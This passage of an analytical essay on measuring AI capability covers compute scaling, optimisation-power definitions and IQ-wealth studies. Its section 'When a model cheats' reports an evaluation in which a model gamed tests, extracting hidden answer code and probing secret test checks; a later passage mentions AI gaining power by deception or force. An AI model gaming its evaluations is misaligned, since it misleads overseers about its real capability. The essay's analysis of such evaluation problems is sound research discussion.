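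Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to their index:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $F$ is the training compute, $k$ is the gain from using more of it, and $b$ depends on the quality of the training method. Averaged over three generations of Meta's Llama models, $k$ was 0.168, so ten times the compute should add 0.39 units. Without better training methods, closing the 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would take about 500 times the compute.

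The formula is useful to a developer planning a larger version of an existing model, but less useful for predicting a new generation, because $b$ changes too. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year, but their estimates for individual model families range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Reasoning models were a change of this kind, and the trend up to September 2024 did not predict them.

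A single index also can't show which tasks a model will fail. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on a benchmark for working out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025 describing tasks by how much they demand of several separate abilities, and models by how much of each ability they have.

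Two tasks that each take a person an hour are equally difficult on METR's scale, even if one needs a lot of legal knowledge and little planning and the other needs little knowledge and a long plan. With a profile of each task's demands, a forecaster could predict that a model with wide knowledge and poor planning would complete the first and fail the second, even if both tasks were new. Kearns's model with several abilities, which did well on unfamiliar benchmarks, is some evidence for this approach. But someone has to choose the abilities first. If a new kind of task depends on an ability that nobody thought to rate, such as exploring a world with unexplained rules, the profile will fail to predict the result, just as a single index would.

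### When a model cheats

Tests record only what a model did, although indices and horizons are meant to measure its capability. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software (METR, 2026). On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others, it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the secret tests checked.

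METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40. When it counted the cheating attempts as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours. When it left them out, the horizon was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

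Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a time horizon of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. The two figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

Counting a cheated task as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with solving a problem that it bypassed. Excluding cheated tasks would be fair if the model cheated at random, but it might cheat mostly on the tasks it is least able to solve, and its score on the rest would then be too high. METR could learn more by rerunning the tasks with the loopholes closed, although a model that searches for loopholes may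 find others.

METR used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models at software and research. That is a sensible way to interpret an unclear result, but a result interpreted using the trend can't also be evidence that the trend has continued.

The model's tendency to cheat therefore made a large difference to a figure meant to describe its capability. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often models cheat. To forecast the horizon METR will measure for a later model, someone would have to predict how capable it will be, how often it will cheat under METR's instructions, and how much of that cheating METR will detect.

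## Is control of resources a measure of intelligence?

Test scores are unreliable when a model has seen the answers or cheats, so a forecaster might prefer to judge an agent by the money, equipment and people it controls, which are harder to fake. For example, someone who has built a large company from nothing is probably good at something.

In October 2008, Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* measuring an agent by how unlikely an equally good result would have been without it. Hanson replied that this didn't yet distinguish intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. A billionaire who wants a glass house on top of a mountain can have one. Such houses don't appear by chance, so the owner has achieved a very unlikely result, perhaps just by signing a cheque. Another reader suggested that wealth is a way to outsource intelligence, since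 anyone who buys an iPhone benefits from the skill of the engineers who designed it.

### Results, inputs and costs

The imagined AI at the start of this report has 10 million dollars. If it started with 10,000 dollars and made the rest by trading, the money is at least partly a result of its ability. If its operators gave it the money, the money is an input that would help even a mediocre system succeed. Once the AI spends the money on a goal, the money is a cost. If another system designs an equally good chip for 1 million dollars, that system seems more able, although it controlled less money.

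Wealth also produces more wealth. Suppose two people invest equally well and earn 5 per cent a year above inflation. One inherited a million dollars and the other 100,000. After thirty years, they have about 4.3 million and 430,000, so the gap has grown from 900,000 dollars to almost 3.9 million.

### IQ and wealth

Zagorsky (2007), in *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, used survey data on American baby boomers. Holding various other factors constant, he found that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, but he found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth. The survey tracked 7,403 people over 25 years, and the correlation between their test scores and later income was .30, according to Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, a page from a psychology textbook.

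It's odd that people with higher IQ scores earned more without becoming richer. Zagorsky's figures imply that someone with ten extra IQ points would earn between 2,340 and 6,160 dollars more a year, and saving a tenth of that would add up over the decades. Perhaps they spent it all, but Zagorsky's method may also have hidden a link between IQ and wealth. Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) reports that people with below-average scores were about as wealthy as higher scorers "in similar circumstances". Those circumstances seem to have included education, since The Wilson Quarterly (2008) gives a separate estimate of over 2,200 dollars in net worth for each extra year of schooling. If a high IQ helps someone complete four more years of education, comparing people with equal schooling leaves the resulting 9,000 dollars or so out of the estimated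 effect of IQ.

However, *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023), a study of the whole Swedish population, found that cognitive ability predicts capital income much better than it predicts earnings from work. Capital income comes from owning things such as shares, so this is hard to reconcile with the idea that ability has nothing to do with wealth. Zagorsky's result probably shows that IQ adds little to a prediction of someone's wealth once a forecaster knows enough other facts about their life.

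### Top earners

These studies use ability to predict money, whereas a forecaster who sees an agent with a lot of money has to infer its ability. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the average ability of men at different wage levels, using data on 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory military test. Men with higher wages generally had higher scores, but only up to about 60,000 euros a year. Above that, average ability stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men who earned just less than them.

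The researchers had expected something like this, because they thought family background and early success matter more than ability at the top. One of them told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck probably plays a major role. Luck could produce both the plateau and the dip. Suppose most people have jobs whose pay closely follows ability, while a few work in fields such as show business, where a lucky break can multiply income by a hundred. Nearly all of the highest earners will then come from the risky fields. Their average ability will be typical of those fields, and may well be lower than that of the best-paid people in ordinary jobs.

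The Swedish pattern doesn't appear in neighbouring countries, though. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, studied similar military and earnings data from Finland. The results resembled Sweden's for the lower 90 per cent of earners, but among the top 10 per cent, average ability rose faster and faster with earnings. In the top 1 per cent, 29 per cent of the men were in the highest of nine score bands. In Sweden, that share fell steeply near the top. In the blog post *IQ matters more at the very top*, Cowen (2024) quotes a later paper by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö that found a similar pattern in data on more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway.

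Nobody has explained the difference. Terviö suggested that the highest Swedish earners might take more of their income as capital gains, which the wage data would miss, or might have tried less hard on the test. He couldn't think of an economic reason why two such similar countries would reward ability so differently. The Finnish and Norwegian results come from far more men and are consistent with each other, so the plateau may be a quirk of Sweden or of its data.

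Even in Finland, the average man in the top 1 per cent of earners scored higher than only about 80 per cent of conscripts on the army's cognitive test. The joint Finnish and Norwegian study found that some men with high scores earned very little, while hardly any of the top earners had very low scores. A large income therefore makes very low ability unlikely, but it's weak evidence of exceptional ability. The army also gave conscripts 218 yes-or-no questions about traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation, and these scores rose with earnings in much the same way as the cognitive scores.

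### Authority and cooperation

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a still looser connection between the two. He points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill at abstract reasoning, physicists should be running the world, but they aren't. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept a government that gives him authority.

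Patel is surely right about authority. A president who loses an election has the same brain the day after leaving office and can no longer give orders to an army. But the example of Stalin doesn't necessarily refute the definition Patel criticises, because Legg and Hutter's version requires success in a wide range of environments. Stalin's power depended on a particular party and state, and without them he might have achieved very little. A fair comparison would put each agent in many different situations with the same starting resources.

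The absence of physicists from high office is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose power and IQ both follow bell curves and correlate at .30, the correlation between income and IQ in Zagorsky's survey. The most powerful of eight billion people would be about 6.33 standard deviations above average in power. Their expected IQ would be .30 × 6.33, or 1.9 standard deviations above average, which is about 128. About 230 million people would score higher. Even if intelligence helped people gain power at every level, the most powerful person would be very unlikely to be the most intelligent.

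Patel argues that intelligence benefits groups more than individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel also says that a country's average IQ correlates more strongly with its success than a person's IQ does with theirs, although rich countries have better schools and health care, which may raise test scores. He expects companies run by AI to beat others through ordinary competition, rather than one AI outthinking everyone.

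One reader replied that thousands of copies of an AI could work together towards the same goals and combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's feel for people. The copies wouldn't need to recruit human staff, but they couldn't grant themselves the right to sign a contract or command a police force. People would have to give them that authority, or they would have to get what they wanted by deception or force. To predict how much power an AI will have, a forecaster therefore needs to know what people will trust it with, which a measure of its ability doesn't include.

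### Humans and chimpanzees

Differences between species are much larger than differences between people. Humans have landed on the Moon, and in many places chimpanzees survive only because people protect them. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers how much different causes contributed to this gap. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and probably works better in other ways too. But there are also many more humans, and they can use speech and writing to pass on what they learn. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is a prominent defender of the view that accumulated culture explains most of the gap.

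No one person could discover electricity and build a power station without earlier people's knowledge. But Yudkowsky notes that chimpanzees that could transfer skills from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. The effects of knowledge and individual ability seem to multiply. Suppose humans have 10 times the individual ability of chimpanzees and 100 times the accumulated knowledge, and that what a species can do is proportional to the product. Humans can then do 1,000 times as much. Taking away their extra ability would remove 90 per cent of this, and taking away their extra knowledge would remove 99 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

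The two explanations still lead to different forecasts about AI. If better brains account for most of the gap, a sufficiently intelligent AI might open a similar gap over humans, even as a single system with little time. If culture accounts for most of it, the big gain came from being able to accumulate knowledge. Humans can already do that, so an AI that learns from their books can't gain the same advantage over them. It would have to pull ahead by adding new knowledge, which might take many systems and a lot of experiments.

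Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only slightly past the threshold. AI systems could copy whole skills to one another, which human teachers can't do. He admits that the first 1 per cent of sharing might be worth more than the other 99 per cent, but he questions this because the printing press led to such large gains so long after speech and writing.

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a group makes 100 discoveries in each generation and passes on a share $c$ of everything it knows. Its knowledge levels off at

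$$S = \frac{100}{1 - c}$$

discoveries. With no sharing, it has 100. If it passes on 90 per cent, it has 1,000, and at 99 per cent it has 10,000. In this model, the last improvements in sharing matter most, which favours Yudkowsky. They might matter much less in reality if the most useful discoveries come first. Humans with libraries may also lose very little of what they write down, although a surgeon's practical skill still largely disappears when the surgeon retires. An AI that could copy such skill would gain most in fields where expertise is hard to write down.

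Yudkowsky also cites the size of the brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy, as evidence. As human ancestors evolved better ways of thinking, they could have done the same thinking with smaller brains and saved energy. Their brains grew instead, so further thinking must still have helped them survive and have children. This does suggest that greater ability remained useful, but perhaps larger brains helped because their owners could learn more from other people, so the growth fits both explanations.

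Data on earnings can't settle the question, since they cover only differences among humans, as Yudkowsky noted in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. If we extend Zagorsky's figures in a straight line, someone with an IQ of 300 would earn $47,000 to $123,000 a year more than someone with an IQ of 100. A drug company would pay far more than that for a system that could reliably design new medicines. Zagorsky's participants lived in one society and could all benefit from its accumulated knowledge, so his figures show what a little more ability is worth to someone who already has that advantage.

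### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky answered Hanson's question about wealth the next day by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". On this definition, an intelligent agent achieves unlikely results in many fields with few resources. He suggested measuring the agent's optimisation power and dividing by the resources it used. If resources were ignored, natural selection would look at least as intelligent as human engineers, because it has produced eyes and wings. But it took billions of years, and Yudkowsky thinks engineers would have done far better with the same time and number of experiments.

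On Overcoming Bias, the blog where both men were writing, Hanson objected that simply dividing optimisation by resources makes little sense. Yudkowsky conceded that the method was naive and gave an example of how it can fail. One mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation using a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits using two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, so the method ranks them as equals.

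Each bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so a 40-bit result is about one in a trillion and an 80-bit result about one in a trillion trillion. A program that guesses at random and keeps the best result, using one operation per guess, should reach about 40 bits after a trillion guesses. Two trillion guesses would add only one bit. The first mind therefore did no better than random guessing. To match the second mind's result, the program would need about 600 billion times as many operations as that mind used. Checking a guess usually takes many operations, which would make the first mind look better, but the second would still be far ahead. Yudkowsky also thought the second mind was probably better designed.

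Systems can also rank differently on efficiency and power. A reader of Overcoming Bias imagined a supercomputer that thinks at the level of an eight-year-old and a phone that uses a thousandth of the resources to think at the level of a seven-year-old. The phone is far more efficient, but most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent. A forecaster should look at total performance to learn what each system can do today, but efficiency becomes important if someone might move the phone's program to the supercomputer.

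### Production functions and partial orderings

Hanson proposed using a production function, which economists use to describe how much a factory or farm produces from given inputs. For an AI, it could be written as

$$Y = f(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n, q)$$

where $Y$ is performance on some task, the $x$'s are inputs such as computing time, data and money, and $q$ stands for features of the system, such as the quality of its methods. The partial derivative $\partial Y/\partial x_1$ gives the extra performance from a little more of the first input when everything else stays the same.

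This is more useful for prediction than a ratio because it shows what would happen with a different budget. Suppose the second mind's method needs a lot of preparation, so it achieves only 25 bits with one trillion operations. The first mind achieves 40 bits with that budget and 41 with two trillion. The first mind is better with the small budget and the second with the large one, which we couldn't learn from a single measurement of each.

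Hanson acknowledged that the functions would be hard to construct, because someone would have to sort an enormous variety of tasks and inputs into a few types and then decide which features count as the system's intelligence. He pointed out that even studying how people's output varies with their IQ is difficult when their other inputs also vary.

Yudkowsky raised several problems with valuing resources. An economist can add up steel and labour using their prices, but somebody first has to work out what they are worth, which also takes intelligence. Two copies of a computer file are worth about as much as one, so it makes little sense to count information like tonnes of steel. If a system trades two units of processing time for one of memory, an observer can't tell whether memory is twice as valuable or the system uses its processor badly. A creative system may also find a way to skip the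 steps that the production function describes. These objections seem strongest against a universal measure of intelligence. A company can still test how its software performs with twice the computing time.

Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering of intelligences, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Suppose three systems have the same budget. On two tasks, system A scores 60 and 70, system B scores 50 and 65, and system C scores 40 and 90. A ranks above B because it's better at both tasks. C can't be ranked against either because it's worse at the first task and better at the second.

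It can also be unclear what it means for two agents to have the same resources. Suppose an AI writes a report in five minutes for two dollars, and a consultant takes eight hours and charges 400 dollars. The AI could produce 96 drafts in the time the consultant takes to write one, or 200 for the consultant's fee. If each has only one attempt, the consultant's report may be better. An IQ test avoids some of this problem by giving everyone the same time and not allowing calculators, but nobody has agreed on equivalent rules for comparing people with machines.

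### A contest decided by computation

In one kind of contest, more computing power is provably enough to win. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* describes a game in which two programs each choose 0 or 1 every round. The predictor wins the round if the choices match, and the evader wins if they differ. Each program can remember its opponent's earlier choices.

Hibbard limits how many steps the evader can take before each choice. He proves that one predictor eventually wins every round against any evader that keeps to the limit. This predictor runs each program on a growing list of all possible evader programs to see what it would have done so far. It discards the programs that don't match the evader's actual choices and predicts whatever the first remaining program would choose next. If the real evader is third on the list, once the predictor has time to run all three, the two programs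 ahead of it can each cause at most one more mistake before the predictor discards them. The same proof works with the roles reversed, so an evader with enough computing power eventually beats every predictor that keeps to a limit.

The advantage has to be enormous, though. There are about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ programs of up to 100 binary digits, and the predictor has to run all of them by round 100. Hibbard says such a predictor would need too much computing time to exist in our universe. The proof also shows only that the predictor wins in the long run, and it could lose many rounds first.

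To find out whether smaller advantages matter, Hibbard had simple programs play the game using tables of their opponent's past behaviour. After each round, the winner's table grew and the loser's shrank. Over a wide range of settings, one side eventually took everything. Hibbard considers this evidence of an unstable arms race, and thinks AI could let a small group of people gain control of markets and politics in the same way. But the rule that winners get larger tables assumes part of what the experiment is meant to show. Both sides also used the same method, so the experiment doesn't test whether a cleverer program could win with a smaller table.

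The weaker side can also defend itself with almost no computing power by tossing a fair coin to make each choice. It then wins half the rounds on average, however powerful its opponent is. In Hibbard's experiments, adding more random choices stopped either side from keeping all the resources. A footballer taking a penalty can do the same by shooting left or right at random. Random choice is much less useful in a contest to design the better aircraft, because almost any random design will fail to fly.

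## What does the small-target definition of optimisation power measure?

The 40 and 80 bits in Yudkowsky's comparison of two minds come from a definition he published in 2008. He illustrated the idea in the essay *Optimization* with a Toyota Corolla. Only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange the car's atoms would produce a vehicle as good as a Corolla. The car's designers therefore hit a tiny target in a huge space of possibilities, and optimisation power measures how tiny that target was.

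### From a target to a number of bits

To apply the definition, an observer needs the agent's preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best for that agent. The observer also needs a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent weren't there. The optimisation power of an outcome $x$ is then

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 P(y \succeq x)$$

where $P$ is the baseline probability of getting some outcome $y$ that ranks at least as high as $x$.

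Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the agent achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability of doing as well by chance is one quarter and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. A result that chance would match or beat only once in a million tries scores 19.9 bits.

Scores for unrelated tasks add up because their probabilities multiply, so an agent can raise its total just by repeating a task. If the baseline player would beat some opponent in one game out of 1,000, a chess program earns 10 bits for each win and 500 bits for fifty wins, without getting any better at chess. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky notes that building the chess computer Deep Blue was a one-time effort for its programmers, but the computer had to search for good moves in every game.

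A single outcome can also be luck. Someone who bets on one number at a roulette wheel with 37 numbers, and wins, has achieved a 5.2-bit result. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore defines the power of an action as the average over the outcomes it might lead to:

$$OP(a) = \sum_x p_a(x)\,OP(x)$$

Here $p_a(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ if the agent takes action $a$. A win counts as 5.2 bits and a loss as zero. The bet wins one time in 37, so its expected power is 0.14 bits. A cheat who controls the ball wins every time and has an expected power of 5.2 bits.

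The honest gambler has no influence over the outcome but still scores 0.14 bits. With eight equally likely outcomes, an agent that picks one at random averages 1.1 bits. A forecaster should compare an agent's average score with this random average.

Yudkowsky also suggests scoring a plan by the share of possible plans that an observer expects to turn out at least as well. The observer has to judge what each plan would lead to, so an agent that understands the world better than the observer may get too low a score. The observer could suspect this if the agent's plans kept turning out better than expected.

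### Choosing the baseline

Suppose the worst of the eight outcomes is a warehouse fire, and an observer splits it into eight kinds of fire. There are now 15 outcomes, two of which are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. If the observer calculates the score by counting outcomes, it rises from 2 bits to 2.9, although the agent has done nothing new. If the observer uses baseline probabilities instead, the eight kinds of fire share the one-eighth chance that the single fire had, and the score stays at 2 bits.

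But someone then has to supply the probabilities. The imagined AI's delivery schedule cut a haulier's fuel bill by a fifth. If a random shuffle of the deliveries would do as well once in $10^{60}$ tries, the schedule scores 199 bits. If the haulier would otherwise have used an experienced planner, who would have matched the schedule one year in eight, it scores 3 bits. The first score shows that the schedule didn't come about by accident, but the second is more useful to a haulier who wants to know what the AI is worth.

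Yudkowsky thinks people usually judge solutions against a baseline that already includes ordinary human ability. They give no credit for an "obvious" solution, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He considered this one reason people in 2008 could say AI had made no progress.

*bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* (2022) raises a puzzle. If an observer knows that a capable agent is present, the observer expects it to get what it wants, so the target is no longer improbable. One reader replied that the relevant probability is the one in the agent's absence. That solves the puzzle in principle, but the researchers answered that this probability can be hard to specify. It's fairly easy to say how a chess game would have gone with random moves, but if an AI has handled a firm's hiring, contracts and accounts for ten years, nobody can say with much confidence what the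 firm would have become without it.

A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world, as judged by the person pressing it, and the other produces a taco. If a world with a taco is better than 99 per cent of outcomes in the baseline, pressing the taco button scores 6.6 bits, while pressing the other might score hundreds. The commenter found this odd, and found it just as odd that someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home would get a very high score for doing so.

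The obvious fix is to include the buttons in the baseline. If the person would otherwise press one at random, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. The commenter anticipated this and objected that finding the right baseline then becomes almost the whole problem. To know that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, we must already know which tasks are easy, which is close to what we wanted to learn from the measure. This objection seems right if optimisation power is meant to be a universal measure. The problem is smaller in a laboratory, where an experimenter can fix one baseline in advance, such as random moves, and score every agent against it.

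### Working out what the agent wanted

The formula also assumes that the observer knows the agent's preferences. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has about one chance in a billion of coming up, so an agent that wanted exactly the sequence that occurred would score 30 bits. Hanson objected that, without some limit on the preferences we consider, we could explain any behaviour as optimisation. For example, a rock lying still would count as a perfect optimiser if we assumed that it most wanted to lie still.

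Yudkowsky's answer is to count the bits needed to state the preferences. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of 30 coin tosses takes 30 bits, so saying that a mind wanted that sequence takes as many bits as listing the tosses. The hypothesis becomes useful if a short description of the mind's goal predicts many later observations. Even then, a simpler explanation may predict the same observations without a goal, such as that the coin always comes up heads.

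A high score isn't always evidence of an agent either. Another reader pointed out that the formula gives the probability of doing this well or better by chance, but an observer also needs to know how probable the actual result would be if an agent were at work. Suppose every agent that might be present would score at least 100 bits. If the result scores 10 bits, chance would do this well or better only one time in 1,024, but none of those agents would score so low, so the result is evidence against their presence.

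### Small targets that are easy to hit

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a test case in a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. The task is to write ten million binary digits so that all neighbouring digits are the same. Only two of the $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so printing either one scores 9,999,999 bits. A beginner could write a program to do this in a few lines.

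Ord compared writing only zeros with writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song when a computer reads them as a music file. Many more strings qualify as pleasant songs, so the score is lower, but composing one is much harder. If there were $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ pleasant songs of that length, writing one would score about a million bits lower than writing only zeros.

Yudkowsky replied that the string of identical digits only seems easier because a person immediately sees the short program that produces it. A solver that could only submit random strings and learn whether each was right or wrong would have more trouble with the identical digits than with the song. He concluded that impressiveness is a more complicated notion that depends on how human minds search, and that optimisation power is a simpler quantity from which to build it.

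His reply is correct for blind guessing, but hardly any solver has to guess blindly. As another reader noted, the identical digits would be far easier than the song if the tester gave partial marks, because a solver could then correct one digit at a time and finish in about ten million steps. Difficulty depends on what feedback a solver gets and what it can work out beforehand, and the definition includes neither.

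A comment on Armstrong's 2012 essay about the measure makes the same point with two mathematical tasks. One is subtraction, finding the number $y$ that makes $x + y = z$. The other is choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. If each task has one right answer among $2^{300}$ candidates, solving either one scores 300 bits. The method a pocket calculator uses is enough for the subtraction, but nobody knows an efficient method for all formulas, and a system that had one could also break much of the encryption that protects online banking. A forecaster who knew only that two systems had each scored 300 bits couldn't tell which was the dangerous one.

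These examples each concern a single task, but Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence requires results in many fields. That excludes the most trivial programs, such as the one that prints only zeros, which would score nothing at chess or route planning. The tester still has to decide which fields to include and how to combine scores of very different sizes. If the tester added the bits, ten million from one trivial task would far outweigh the scores from everything else.

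### Search with unlimited time

Several readers objected that trying every possibility is the best way to maximise the score. With enough time, a program that does this will always find the top-ranked outcome and so get the highest score available, without any insight. A defender of the measure replied that the score depends on the outcome the system actually achieves, and that a program still searching when someone switches it off after a year has achieved nothing.

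The reply works for a particular machine with a particular deadline. Suppose a program tests a million random candidates a second and keeps the best. After ten minutes it should have reached about 29 bits, and after ten years about 48. The same method has two different scores, so it makes sense to speak of the optimisation power of a system with its hardware and time limit, but not of an algorithm by itself. (Yudkowsky's idea of dividing by resources was meant to help with this.)

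A later reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested separating power from effort. Power is the effect that outsiders can see, however the agent produced it. Effort depends on the search method and how much work each step takes. A forecaster needs to know a system's power to estimate how much it will change the world tomorrow, given the same machines and the same kind of task. To estimate how it will do with a thousand times the computing time, or on an unfamiliar task, the forecaster also needs to know about its search method.

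### One rank better can mean a little or a lot

Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, objected that the score measures how rare a solution is but not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits rarer than the best human one but only slightly better, and he thought such an AI would be nothing to fear.

One reader answered that this is a fact about the problem rather than a fault in the measure. If all solutions have a value between 0 and 1, and half are worth at least 0.99, one bit is enough to reach 0.99 and a hundred more can add at most 0.01. The reader is right, but Armstrong's point still matters to a forecaster, who can't infer the consequences from the number of bits without knowing how value is spread across the possible outcomes.

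An action with a small score can also have enormous consequences. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that will determine whether the world is saved or destroyed, when nobody knows which way it's set. Anyone who makes sure it's in the right position has exerted one bit of optimisation. Printing Ord's string scores almost ten million times as much.

A ranking of outcomes also can't always show which action is better when the results are uncertain. Suppose five outcomes run from A, the worst, to E, the best. One action gives a 70 per cent chance of D and a 30 per cent chance of B. Another gives a 60 per cent chance of E and a 40 per cent chance of A. The ranking doesn't settle which action is better, because that depends on how much better E is than D and how much worse A is than B.

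*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) considers using the bits themselves as values, which an observer could average over uncertain outcomes and add up over time. This amounts to rewarding the agent one unit per bit. A guaranteed one-in-a-thousand result would then be worth about as much as a coin toss between a one-in-a-million result and the worst possible outcome. Few people would accept that toss if the worst outcome were bankruptcy. The essay gives this as a reason to doubt that a pure ranking is very useful. It also notes that the observer must choose when to measure. An AI that saves money by skipping maintenance might score well after one year and badly after five.

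### Attempts to include utility

The natural fix is to use a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to show how much better one is than another. Economists usually derive these numbers from the gambles an agent would accept, which leaves the zero point and the size of the unit arbitrary, as with Celsius temperatures. Doubling all the utilities, or adding 100 to each, doesn't change the preferences they describe, so it shouldn't change a sensible measure of optimisation power either.

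*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility upwards from the worst outcome. The score is then minus the logarithm of the fraction of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The best outcome supplies four sevenths of the expected utility, so it scores 0.8 bits. The middle and best outcomes together supply all of it, so the middle one scores 0.

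This repair was meant to give the second best of three outcomes a higher score when it's nearly as good as the best, but that outcome scores 0 whether its utility is 3 or 1. The researchers gave up the idea for a different reason, which is that someone can change the scores by inventing a terrible outcome with no chance of happening. The scores rise under their formula, though they describe them as falling. With an impossible outcome of utility −1,000 on the list, the best outcome scores 1.6 bits and the second best 0.6, almost exactly what rank alone would give.

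*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) takes a different approach. An efficient code gives common things short names. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for E and four symbols for Q. Wentworth imagines a code that treats the outcomes an agent wants as if they were common. If the agent wants a house, a world with a finished house has a shorter description than a world with a pile of timber, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

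Any utility function can be turned into such a code by giving each outcome a pretend probability proportional to $2^{u(x)}$, where $u(x)$ is its utility. Outcomes with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 get probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and their descriptions are 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8 bits long. Moving the world from the worst outcome to the best shortens the description by 2 bits, which equals the gain in utility. Maximising expected utility is therefore the same as minimising the average length of the description.

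Wentworth hoped that this link would help build a theory of agents, and it may. However, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that it doesn't work as a measure of power. If we multiply the utilities by ten, the agent makes the same choices, but the move from worst to best now saves 20 bits.

### Seven desired properties

Later in 2023, the same researchers asked whether any measure based on utility could do better. They listed seven properties that they wanted the score of an action to have:

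1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number doesn't change it.
3. Adding a constant to all the utilities doesn't change it.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. A random choice between two actions scores the weighted average of their scores.
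7. The measure is interesting and not weird. It should offer some insight that expected utility doesn't, and an invented outcome that can't happen shouldn't upset it.

Yudkowsky's measure has the second, third and sixth properties. It lacks the fifth because it uses only the ranking of outcomes. If the three equally likely outcomes from the earlier example have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A coin toss between the best and the worst has an expected utility of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

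The researchers then proved that any measure with the first six properties is just expected utility in different units. By the sixth property, the score of an action must be an average of scores for individual outcomes. By the fifth, these averages must rank all gambles in the same order as expected utility does. A standard theorem of decision theory says that two sets of numbers can rank all gambles alike only if one is a stretched and shifted version of the other, and the fourth property fixes the shift. One measure of this kind is

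$$OP(a) = \frac{E_a(u) - E_0(u)}{u(x_1) - u(x_2)}$$

where $E_a(u)$ is the expected utility after the action, $E_0(u)$ is the expected utility in the baseline, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two reference outcomes, with $x_1$ the better one. If an action raises someone's expected utility from 10 to 30 and the reference outcomes are 5 apart, it scores 4. That isn't very interesting, so the seventh property fails. Since "interesting" has no exact definition, this falls short of a strict proof that the seven properties conflict. A cleverer choice of units might still reveal something, though the researchers saw the result as fairly strong evidence against it.

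The researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the sixth property. His measure asks how much someone would have to disturb the baseline probabilities, at the very least, to do as well as the action did. An agent that turns everything upside down for a small gain gets credit only for the small disturbance that would have been enough. For an action that improves matters, the formula is

$$OP(a) = \min_{p' :\, E_{p'}(u) \ge E_a(u)} \; \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{p'(x)}$$

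where $p$ is the baseline and $p'$ is any distribution that does at least as well as the action. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For an action that makes things worse, a similar formula gives a negative score.

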